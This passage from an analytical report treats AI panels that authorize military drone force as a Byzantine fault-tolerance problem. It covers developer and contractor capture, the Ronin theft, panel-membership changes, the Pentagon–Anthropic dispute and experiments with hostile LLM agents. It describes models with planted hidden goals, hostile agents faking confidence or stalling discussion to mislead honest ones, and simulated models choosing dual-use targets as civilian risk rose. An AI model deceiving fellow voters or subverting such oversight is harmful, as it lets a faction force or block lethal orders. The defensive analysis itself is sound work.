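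## What must a faction capture: a model, a developer or the list of members?

In the Byzantine rule, f is the number of captured models, but a faction may not have to capture them one at a time. One company may make several of the models on a panel, and anyone who controls that company gets all their votes at once. The panel's security therefore depends on how many separate captures it takes to force or block an order. A faction may not need to capture any model if it can change which models vote.

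### Seven models from three developers

Suppose Developer A supplies three of the seven models, and Developers B and C supply two each. An order needs five approvals, so the forcing count is five, and the blocking and splitting counts are both three. In theory, this panel withstands the capture of any two models.

A faction that subverts Developer A has three votes. It can block every order, and it may be able to split the fleet if the drones count votes separately. Subverting either of the other developers as well gives it five votes, enough to force an attack. Developers B and C together hold four votes, so a faction that subverts only those two would need one honest member to vote in error to force an order.

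A lower threshold works better if there is one sound gate. With four approvals, no single developer can force or block an order, but any two can do both. Three models, one from each developer, would give the same protection under majority rule, so the other four add nothing against captured developers. In general, with three developers, the smallest number who can force an order plus the smallest number who can block one is never more than four, because if no two developers can force an order, the one left out can always block it.

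### Hosts, contractors and related models

A faction could capture several models through the company that hosts them, as well as through a developer. Suppose one cloud company, Host X, runs the five models from Developers A and B, while Host Y runs those from Developer C. If Host X's staff can alter the models or use their signing keys, they control five votes. Secure hardware might prevent that, but the staff could still block every order by disconnecting all five models.

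A contractor may also adapt the models for military use by writing their instructions, training them on military material and passing them orders and evidence. If one contractor does this for all seven, a faction inside it might control the whole panel. Some military software made by a single contractor already uses models from different developers. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a Pentagon official describes personnel using both OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, a system made by Palantir.

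| What the faction captures | Votes it controls | Can force an order (5) | Can block every order (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer B or Developer C | 2 | No | No |
| Developer A | 3 | No | Yes |
| Developers B and C | 4 | No | Yes |
| Developer A and one other | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Host Y | 2 | No | No |
| Host X | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The contractor | 7 | Yes | Yes |

Models can also be related through their training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to it, though generally only when both started from the same base model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the team without access to the model's internals or training data did not.

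The researchers planted the traits in these laboratory experiments, so the results do not show that any model in service has a secret loyalty. But they give a designer reason to check where each model came from. If two companies adapt the same downloadable model, both versions might inherit a hidden behavior from the original, and the panel would have fewer independent members than suppliers.

### Listing what can fall together

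The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer generalized the Byzantine bound to allow for such groups. They replaced the number f with an *adversary structure*, a list of the sets of participants that an adversary might corrupt together. A protocol must withstand the corruption of any one set on the list, but it need not withstand the corruption of two sets at once.

Hirt and Maurer studied groups that calculate a result together while keeping their private information secret. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarize the conditions:

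- If corrupted participants may do anything, no three sets on the list may together cover all the participants.
- If the adversary can only read the corrupted participants' information, no two sets may cover them all.
- The two-set condition is also enough against participants who may do anything, provided that the group has a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone, and accepts a tiny chance of error.

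The three-set condition applies to quorums too. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) credits Malkhi and Reiter with proving that a Byzantine quorum system exists if and only if no three sets cover all the participants. The familiar rule, n > 3f, is the special case in which any f participants might fail together, because three sets can then cover at most 3f participants.

In the example, the list contains Developer A's three models, Developer B's two and Developer C's two. Those three sets cover all seven models, so the panel fails the three-set condition.

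The panel must be able to decide even if Developer A's models stay silent, so the models from B and C must form a quorum. It must also be able to decide if Developer B's models stay silent, so the models from A and C must form another. Only Developer C's models belong to both quorums. If C is the captured developer, its models can support one order in the first quorum and a conflicting order in the second. This is the three generals problem, with each developer as a general, and changing the threshold or adding models from the same three developers cannot solve it.

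The panel does meet the two-set condition, because the two largest developers together supply only five of the seven models. This fits the earlier result that a threshold of four protects against any one developer when every vote goes to one sound gate.

Replacing one of Developer A's models with one from a fourth developer also solves the problem for separate vote counters. The four developers then supply two, two, two and one of the seven models, so any three of them supply at most six. With a threshold of five, a faction that captures any one developer gets at most two votes, too few to force, block or split.

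The list must also include the hosts and contractors. If one host runs the models from two of the four developers, that host and the other two developers again cover the whole panel. A simple way to avoid this is to let no developer, host or contractor control more than two of the seven models, so that any three of them cover at most six.

A larger group might have to withstand the loss of a whole host and scattered failures elsewhere. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) groups participants by a shared attribute, which could be their host. In one of its proofs, each set of participants that may fail together includes everyone at fewer than a third of the hosts, plus fewer than a sixth of the participants at each of the other hosts. For any three such sets, there is at least one host that none of them fully includes, and together they contain less than half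 of its participants. Fewer than a third of three hosts is none, so withstanding the loss of a whole host requires at least four hosts.

A long list can require a long protocol. Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* shows that for some lists, the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of participants. This matters little for a panel of seven. An incomplete list is a bigger danger, because the condition does not protect against a shared weakness that the designer did not know about.

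### The Ronin theft

Ronin, a cryptocurrency network for the online game Axie Infinity, had such a weakness in 2022. Its "bridge" let players move money to and from another network. Nine computers called validators held signing keys, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis, the company that operated Ronin, ran four of the validators, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, ran a fifth.

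Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the operator's own account, reports that Sky Mavis had so many users in November 2021 that it asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

On March 23, 2022, an attacker inside Sky Mavis's systems used the company's four keys and the leftover permission to approve two withdrawals. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune valued the two together at about $622 million. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

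Ronin's later account, *Back to Building*, traced the break-in to one employee whom attackers had targeted with deceptive messages. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

Officially the forcing count was five validators, but the attacker needed to break into only one company, Sky Mavis. The company controlled four validators, and an old permission still let it sign for a fifth. Even without that permission, anyone who controlled Sky Mavis would have needed just one more signature. Listing the company's four validators as a single set would have revealed that danger, but finding the fifth vote required checking who could still sign for whom.

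Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators, soon increased it from nine to 11, and planned to have more than 100 eventually. Adding validators helps only if other organizations control the new ones, since a company with access to most of 100 keys is as dangerous as one with access to five of nine.

Sky Mavis also raised the threshold to eight of nine validators. Five stolen signatures would no longer be enough, but any two validators could block every withdrawal by failing to sign. The company had chosen five because some validators could not keep up with the network, so the higher threshold also made ordinary breakdowns more disruptive.

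### Changing the panel without capturing it

Sky Mavis announced the new threshold on the day it discovered the theft and replaced its own validators two days later. The power to change the threshold and replace members is useful in an emergency, but a faction with that power over a weapons panel would not need to capture any existing model. It could replace five of the seven models with its own, or lower the threshold to one and supply a single vote.

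Smaller changes may be enough for a faction that already has some votes. Suppose it has captured two of the seven models and the threshold is fixed at five. Adding three models of its own would let it force an order. Removing one uncaptured model would let it block every order, because only four uncaptured models would remain. Removing models would never let it force an order, though, because it would still have only two of the five votes it needs.

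The risks differ if the threshold is always two-thirds of the current members. The faction would have to add eight models to force an order, giving it ten votes out of 15. But it could also remove four uncaptured models, leaving three members and a threshold of two, which its two captured models would meet. A designer who expects political leaders to find it easier to remove a model than to add one has a reason to require a fixed number of approvals rather than a fixed share.

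Changing several members at once is dangerous even if every model is honest and votes only once. Suppose the panel replaces three of its seven models, but half the drones are out of contact and still use the old list. The two lists contain ten different models, so five can approve one order under the old list while the other five approve a conflicting order under the new one.

If the panel replaces only one model, the old and new lists together contain eight different models, so any two groups of five share at least two models, compared with three on an unchanged panel. The panel should therefore replace one model at a time and wait until every drone has the new list. If it does not, the drones should refuse orders until they have checked that their list is current.

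### When the faction has time

A faction might also capture models one after another over months or years. Cryptographers call an attacker who moves between participants a *mobile adversary*. A panel that withstands two captured models at a time may still fail if the faction keeps control of the first two while capturing others.

Engineers can regularly restore each model from a trusted copy and give it a new signing key. Suppose a faction captures one model every two months. Without renewal, after ten months it has the five votes it needs to force an order. If engineers renew every model every six months, the faction can hold three at once, which is enough to block an order. If they renew every four months, it can hold only two. In general, engineers must renew the models before the faction can capture enough of them to force, block or split.

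This calculation assumes that renewal removes whatever gave the faction control. Reinstalling a model does not help if its developer trained a secret loyalty into the original. A new key does not help if the faction still has access to the computer that stores it, and an old key remains dangerous until every drone rejects it. Permissions need to expire too. The permission Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis still worked about three months after the reason for it had ended.

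Renewal also creates an opening for attack. If one team reinstalls all seven models on the same day, a faction inside that team can capture the whole panel. To prevent this, separate teams could each renew one model at a time and check its digital fingerprint against a copy that someone else holds. An upgraded model needs more than this check and counts as a new member for voting purposes, because it may judge orders differently from the version that testers approved.

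### Who chose the Pentagon's AI suppliers

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides evidence about who might control a panel's membership, although it concerned supply contracts and none of the models involved had a vote on whether to use force.

In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, but by then the dispute had ended the plan to add Claude, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

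Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

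President Trump and Hegseth had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also said he came to doubt that the software would keep working after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. In April, the acting attorney general said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to MeriTalk.

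Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor came from a misunderstanding and told the court it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also said the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views on AI safety.

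Courts reached different conclusions under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. On the kill switch, it answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

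Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. At the start of December 2026, the designation that the D.C. Circuit had upheld still kept Claude out of the department's systems.

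The department made the change quickly. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. The secretary did not need the other suppliers' consent or a court's permission, and the main rulings came five or six months after he acted. A faction controlling a defense ministry could use a similar delay to change a panel before judges decided whether that was lawful.

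Henderson's warning suggests that a faction could gain votes less visibly, without replacing anyone, if developers who have seen a competitor lose its place adjust their own models to approve more orders.

Still, governments have good reasons to want the power to remove a supplier. The court majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. On a panel, such a shutdown would be a form of blocking. Michael said that, whatever the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, because the leading developer changes so often. Having several suppliers would also make it easier to remove one without grounding the fleet, if the remaining models could still meet the threshold. In the original example, removing Developer A would leave only four models, too few to give an order the five approvals it needs.

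### Should changing the panel be as hard as using force?

One possible rule is that changing the panel should be at least as hard as authorizing force. If an attack needs five approvals but replacing a model needs only three, a faction with three captured models can replace two of the others and then launch the attack. The number of models a faction must capture to force an attack is therefore the lower of the two thresholds. The rule also applies to human signatures. If an attack needs a court's approval but a minister alone can change the list of members, the minister can install models that accept forged court approvals, unless the gate checks the court's signature separately.

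Requiring five approvals for every change closes this route, but it also lets three captured models block the defense of the parliament and then their own removal. Lowering the threshold for removals to three would solve that problem, but a faction with three captured models could then remove the other four. Nothing could launch after that, because only three models would remain and force would still require five approvals.

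The rule therefore works best for changes that could help a faction force an order, such as adding a model, replacing one or lowering the threshold. Such changes should need at least as many approvals as an attack, and a waiting period would give courts and legislators time to object. They should arguably be harder to approve than the use of force, because an attack is over in hours, but a captured model added to the panel can vote on every later order.

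Suspending a suspicious model can be easier, as long as the threshold stays fixed and the suspended model's place stays empty. A panel of seven with a threshold of five can suspend one model and still withstand the capture of another. If it suspended two, a single captured model could block every authorization. The gate could accept only one suspension at a time and end it after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

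A government can stop paying a developer, and a cloud company can disconnect a model, whatever the voting rule. If the gate keeps the threshold at five and rejects any new member without enough valid signatures, these actions can ground the drones but cannot launch them. Grounding the drones may be all that a faction with its own soldiers needs.

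## Do language models reach agreement when some of them are hostile?

The models on a panel could judge an order separately and vote, or they could discuss it first. Discussion might help, because one model may notice a forged document that the other six missed. But it also gives a captured model a chance to mislead the others. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly with puzzles and exam questions. They call each participant an *agent*, which here means a copy of a language model with its own instructions.

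### Four honest agents and three hostile ones

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues tested a group that resembles a panel with captured models. They gave competition mathematics problems to four honest agents and three hostile agents that gave wrong answers. The honest agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a leading model at the time, and solved every problem when working alone. The group then exchanged answers for six rounds under one of two sets of rules.

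Under the first set, each agent states its confidence, and the others adopt answers from more confident agents. The hostile agents always claimed complete confidence, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100 percent to 10 percent. Under the second, which Lee and colleagues designed, each honest agent ignores these claims and scores the answers itself. It discards up to three that score lower than its own, then revises its answer. Accuracy fell only to 93 percent.

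A majority vote on the seven agents' first answers, without discussion, would have beaten both. It would have been correct every time because all four honest agents started with the right answer. Seven is also the smallest panel that can withstand three captured models at a single gate.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the first set of rules in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* and reported that groups of seven could withstand six faulty agents. But the faulty agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside one GPT-4o-mini, and they did not lie about their confidence. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. A weak model that reports low confidence will copy a better answer, which a captured model has no reason to do.

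The version that estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity performed best. On a weapons panel, this method would require access to every developer's model, and a captured developer might supply false readings. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group answered only three of the ten safety questions correctly, even with every agent connected to all the others.

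### Failures without any hostile agents

Groups can also fail to agree when every agent is honest. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and had each choose red or blue. Each agent could see only its neighbors' choices. The agents earned nothing unless they all chose the same color within 50 rounds. If they did, half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse.

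GPT-5.6-sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. In the same versions of the game, six open models, which anyone can download, agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. When some easier versions are included, the open models agreed in 165 of 2,160.

The shape of the network also affected agreement. When Jones and colleagues arranged the agents in nine tight clusters of four, GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement in 18 of 30 games when neighbors could write to each other, and in none when they could not. In the other networks it reached agreement in 111 of 120 games. Agents that follow their neighbors can get stuck when clusters settle on different colors. A panel of seven could avoid this by connecting every model to all the others.

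GPT-5.6-sol did well partly because it gave up its preferred color more readily than the other models and followed the majority more closely. That helps when either color is acceptable. But a model judging whether an attack is lawful should not change its judgment just because the others have, especially if some of them are captured.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, removed the competing incentives. Each agent ran one of two open Qwen3 models, started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and had no reason to prefer any number. In each round, the agents sent each other a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

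When no agent is hostile and every message arrives, ordinary programs can agree in one round by exchanging their numbers and choosing the smallest. The Qwen3 agents succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent.

Even when no agents were hostile, a warning that some might be also reduced the larger model's success rate, from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. If a panel's models had to reach agreement by discussion, telling them to watch for captured members could make deadlock more likely.

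More capable models can probably coordinate in larger groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that the group size at which coordination breaks down grows exponentially with a model's language ability. But discussion still takes time. In one test in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), agents needed 9 rounds to agree when running GPT-5.4-Mini, 11 with Claude Opus 4.8, and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A panel responding to an attack on the parliament might not have time for that many rounds.

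### How hostile agents cause deadlock

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running the larger Qwen3 model. The hostile agents rarely caused a safety failure, in which the group settles on an invalid result. More often they caused a liveness failure by keeping the group from finishing within 50 rounds.

Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. With nine agents, stopping took six votes, so four agents could block it by withholding theirs. The hostile agent had only one vote, but it could use its numbers and arguments to keep the honest agents from settling on a value and voting to stop. If the nine had voted separately at a gate, the hostile agent could only have withheld its own vote.

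Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Some hostile agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Under the 3f + 1 rule, 15 honest agents with a suitable algorithm could withstand up to seven hostile ones, but the Llama agents often failed with only two.

Anand and Pappas then added a simple filter. Before an honest agent chose its next number, ordinary software removed the highest and lowest proposals it had received. With two hostile agents, for example, the filter removed two numbers from each end. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten runs of each version. The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's answers are.

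| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile, no filter | Two hostile, with filter | Four hostile, no filter | Four hostile, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs are too few to measure the rates precisely, but the filter's effect is large. With six hostile agents and no filter, the group never agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also worked when it removed six numbers from each end but only four, two or none of the agents were hostile. This is useful because a designer is more likely to know an upper limit on the number of captured models than the exact number.

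The filter worked so well partly because the hostile agents did not know about it and chose extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter would also add nothing to a yes-or-no vote. If an approval counts as one and a refusal as zero, removing the two highest and two lowest votes leaves the same side ahead.

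### Why the theorems still hold

These failures do not contradict the theorems on Byzantine agreement. The theorems guarantee only that, for a large enough group, an algorithm exists that will bring the honest members to agreement. In the theorems, an honest member sends exactly the messages the algorithm requires and applies its decision rule without error.

The Llama agents had no such algorithm. They had instructions to move towards most of the other proposals, and each model chose its next number itself. Under the theorems, a model that departs from the required algorithm is faulty even if nobody has captured it. A group with two hostile agents may therefore have many more than two faulty agents.

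Telling a model which algorithm to use may not ensure that it uses it correctly. In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026), GPT and Gemini both recalled a textbook method for reaching consensus, but they often failed on their first attempt at a related problem, in which the participants must either all complete a transaction or all cancel it. Even a model that can describe an algorithm perfectly might make a mistake while carrying it out, whereas ordinary software can run the same steps every time.

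An algorithm can succeed against more hostile agents than the theorems allow without contradicting them. Anand and Pappas's filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents. Above the limit, every algorithm is vulnerable to some attack, but other attacks may fail. A hostile faction would look for an attack that works, so a designer cannot rely on a group having survived a weaker one.

### Separate votes counted by ordinary software

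It is safer to have each model judge the order alone and leave the rest to ordinary software that engineers have verified. The software gives every model the same order and evidence, counts the votes and, if separate drones need it, sets the sequence of orders. A captured model can then cast a false vote, but it cannot argue with the other models or stall a discussion.

The cloud-computing prototype that He and Yu built works this way. Each model votes from a sealed environment and cannot contact the others. In tests on new scenarios, a single AI agent checking its own proposals approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe ones, while panels of varied models with different specialist roles approved 0.3 percent. The panels also rejected fewer safe proposals, 3.1 percent compared with 8.7 percent for the single agent.

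Panels of the same sizes that used only one model approved 21.0 percent of the unsafe proposals. That model was small, so its lower ability may explain part of the gap between these panels and the varied ones. In a simulation where the models' errors were perfectly correlated, the varied panels' approval rate for unsafe proposals rose from 0.3 percent to 8.4 percent.

The test by He and Yu is closer to authorizing force than the number games, because the models approved or refused actions that could do serious damage. But it had no hostile voters, and its scenarios came from templates. The results therefore support having varied models judge separately, but they don't show how well that arrangement withstands capture.

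In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) tested a system with hostile evaluators. One set of models answered exam questions separately, and another set scored the answers. Software combined the scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all the scores, which a few extreme scores cannot move far. For one question, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators but failed with seven, as they had calculated.

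On 100 questions, Jo and Park's method chose the right answer 71 times. They estimated that requiring a two-thirds vote for one leader's answer would give 64 correct answers, and that a majority vote would give 50. These estimates assume that the group accepts a mediocre answer whenever enough agents have worse ones, so they have little bearing on a vote on a single order. The honest evaluators also disagreed widely, giving one correct answer scores from 19 to 100. Jo and Park warn that such disagreement could give hostile evaluators more influence.

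Hostile agents can exploit a bad voting rule even when the software counts votes correctly. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) report such a rule in their own protocol, where agents judge whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favor of "insufficient," and two hostile agents vote "support." The published tie-break rule would settle the five-to-five tie as "support," certifying a view that only three of the eight honest agents held. The researchers fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. A threshold of six out of ten would also have prevented it.

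Their protocol also tried to certify that the agents agreed on their reasons. Xu and colleagues proved that certifying reasons could not produce more certified decisions than a vote count with the same guarantees, and in their tests both methods reached decisions on the same tasks. It was also difficult to detect hostile agents that voted with the majority but gave corrupted explanations. A filter that compared the meanings of the explanations caught at most 8 percent of the corrupted ones, while one that compared their wording caught 38 to 80 percent. Both filters wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest explanations.

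The honest agents' explanations varied so much that those of the corrupted agents did not stand out. A stricter answer format made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike. A panel could therefore require models to give their reasons in a fixed format for later investigators, while the gate counts only the votes.

### What is lost without discussion

Models that vote separately cannot correct one another. Lee and colleagues tested their filter on 500 mathematics problems with a group of four stronger honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile one. After six rounds in one network, the weaker agents' accuracy had risen from 43 to 60 percent and the stronger agents' from 68 to 71 percent. A panel of highly capable models might therefore gain less from discussion than a mixed one.

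The benefit also depends on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways for groups of debating agents to make decisions. Consensus methods improved performance by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks, while voting improved it by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks. Judging an order may require both knowledge and reasoning, since a model has to know the law and work out how it applies.

Discussion is especially useful when participants have different information. In the color game, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol agents sent their neighbors information about distant parts of the network that those neighbors could not see. A panel could share information without a debate if each model submitted any documents it had found and software sent the full collection to every model before the vote. A captured model could still submit a forgery, but it could not see which models were undecided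 and tailor its arguments to them.

### How close the tests come to decisions about force

Most of these groups faced weaker opponents than a panel might face. The hostile agents proposed extreme numbers, repeated wrong answers or followed simple scoring rules. Berdoz and colleagues did not let their hostile agents send different messages to different agents, the main danger in the Byzantine generals problem. But many of the honest agents ran on small open models, and GPT-5.6-sol's results suggest that better models would reach agreement more often. The failure rates therefore cannot predict how a panel of the newest models would perform.

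The tasks were also harmless, and many had an answer that the researchers could check. A vote on whether to fire at a building would involve incomplete evidence and disputed law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examined military decisions by individual models in a simulated conflict. Every model repeatedly chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, and the estimated danger to civilians rose during the simulation. Models that share this tendency might quickly agree to strike such a target, and so pass a test that measured only agreement.

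## How should the threshold be chosen?

When models vote separately and a gate counts the votes, the designer still has to pick k. The right number depends on what the models are voting on, so the designer should work through these steps for each kind of order:

1. Name the action and its default, which is what happens if too few models approve. If an attack fails to win approval, the drones stay on the ground. If a defense fails to win approval, the attackers keep coming.
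2. Set three limits. Up to *a* captured models must be unable to force the order, up to *b* must be unable to block it, and up to *s* must be unable to split the fleet. A single gate that handles one order at a time makes the limit on splitting unnecessary.
3. Test the whole panel to estimate e and u, the honest errors in each direction.
4. Find the thresholds that meet every limit. k must be at least *a* + e + 1 to prevent forcing and at most n − *b* − u to prevent blocking. If weapons count votes separately, k must also be more than (n + *s*)/2.
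5. If several thresholds work, compare their costs. If none works, enlarge the panel or relax a limit.

He and Yu give the same test with a single number, f, in place of the three limits.

Suppose seven models vote at one gate. The designer wants to withstand three captured models that try to force an attack and two that try to block one, and expects at most one honest model to approve an unlawful order. The threshold must be five, because an unlawful order could get four approvals and a proper order is guaranteed only five. If one honest model might also fail to approve a proper order, only four approvals are guaranteed and no threshold works. The designer could then add an eighth model, or accept that two captured models can block an attack. If the drones count votes separately and two captured models must not be able to make them accept conflicting orders, the panel needs nine models and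 a threshold of six.

Errors may exceed the estimated limits e and u. If the chance of this is 1 percent for e and 2 percent for u, both limits hold at least 97 percent of the time, even if the two kinds of error are related. The panel must also be able to vote in the time available, and the public must accept that models can veto an elected government's order.

### Trading liveness for safety

Most Byzantine protocols tolerate the same number of faulty participants for safety as for liveness. Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, set the two numbers separately. Let β be the number of faulty participants the protocol must tolerate without making conflicting decisions when message delays are unpredictable, and let γ be the number it must tolerate without failing to decide when messages arrive on time. With n participants in total, a protocol exists only if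 β + 2γ < n. Setting both β and γ to f gives the familiar n > 3f.

For a panel without honest errors, this is the condition for preventing both splitting and blocking, with *s* as β and *b* as γ. The table shows the resulting trade-off in how many captured models a panel of seven can withstand.

| Threshold (k) | Trying to force an order | Trying to block every order | Trying to split the fleet |
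|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The group can withstand more faulty participants when messages arrive on time. If γ is also less than half of n, it can avoid conflicting decisions unless every participant is faulty. But if an outsider, such as a drone that has been out of contact, must be able to check a decision from its signatures alone, γ plus the number of faulty participants the group can withstand without conflicting decisions must be less than n. With seven models and a γ of two, the panel could withstand four captured models that try to split the fleet while the links work, but only two once a faction jams the links.

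*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) tolerates more corrupt participants by assuming that some of them have no interest in blocking decisions. An *alive-but-corrupt* participant tries to cause conflicting decisions but otherwise helps the group decide. In a payment network, for example, a thief can profit by spending the same money twice, but stopping the network earns nothing and costs the thief fees.

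Their protocol uses two quorums, which they express as fractions of the participants. The participants need a fraction q_r to run the protocol, and each client that relies on a decision waits for a fraction q_c, which is at least as large. Two conditions apply:

- All faulty participants together must make up less than q_c + q_r − 1.
- Fully Byzantine participants, which may also block, must make up at most 1 − q_c.

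With q_r at 70 percent and q_c at 80 percent, the group can withstand 20 percent Byzantine participants plus almost 30 percent that are alive but corrupt. The total is well over a third, although the Byzantine share alone is below a third.

Whether captured models on a weapons panel would block authorization depends on what the plotters want. A faction that plans to use the drones itself has a reason to keep them working and to keep its models above suspicion, while a faction with its own soldiers wants the drones grounded. A designer who doesn't know which faction to expect should assume that every captured model may block, which means giving up the extra fault tolerance gained by assuming that some won't.

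Separate client thresholds are more useful. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a client might wait for more votes before accepting a $1 million payment than a $5 one. Similarly, drones might need approval from four of seven models to guard the parliament and from six to clear it. If two conflicting orders have thresholds k₁ and k₂, an attacker must capture at least k₁ + k₂ − n models to get both approved, which is three here. A client that underestimates the number of faulty participants may later have to reverse a decision it accepted, but a drone that has fired cannot do this.

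Waiting longer can also buy safety. In *Orcaella* (2026), a client can withstand additional alive-but-corrupt participants by accepting two more message delays.

Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, measured how much very high thresholds delay confirmation. They applied several thresholds to four and a half months of records from Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators vote on blocks of transactions. Under a 99 percent threshold, 95 percent of blocks were confirmed within 30 minutes, 60 percent longer than the same share took under Ethereum's usual two-thirds rule. With the higher threshold, conflicting blocks could both be confirmed only if about 98 percent of validators were faulty, instead of a third.

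The delay added by the higher threshold grew when a software bug took many validators offline on May 12, 2023. Confirmation stopped for about 70 minutes under the two-thirds rule and for about three and a half hours under the 99 percent threshold. A threshold that causes little delay in exercises may likewise cause a long one during a coup, when the government most needs the drones. Neu and colleagues note that users can switch to a lower threshold during an outage, but on a weapons panel that would give a faction a reason to cause one.

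### What the probabilities add

The limits determine what a faction can do with a given number of captured models, but not how likely it is to capture that many. Suppose, for illustration, that a faction has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of seven models, independently of the others. The two middle columns give the chance that the faction holds enough votes to force or block an order. The last two also include a 1 percent chance that it captures all seven together, perhaps through a shared contractor.

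| Threshold (k) | Can force, independent capture | Can block, independent capture | Can force, with joint capture | Can block, with joint capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 1.02% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% | 1.00% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 1.00% | 53% |

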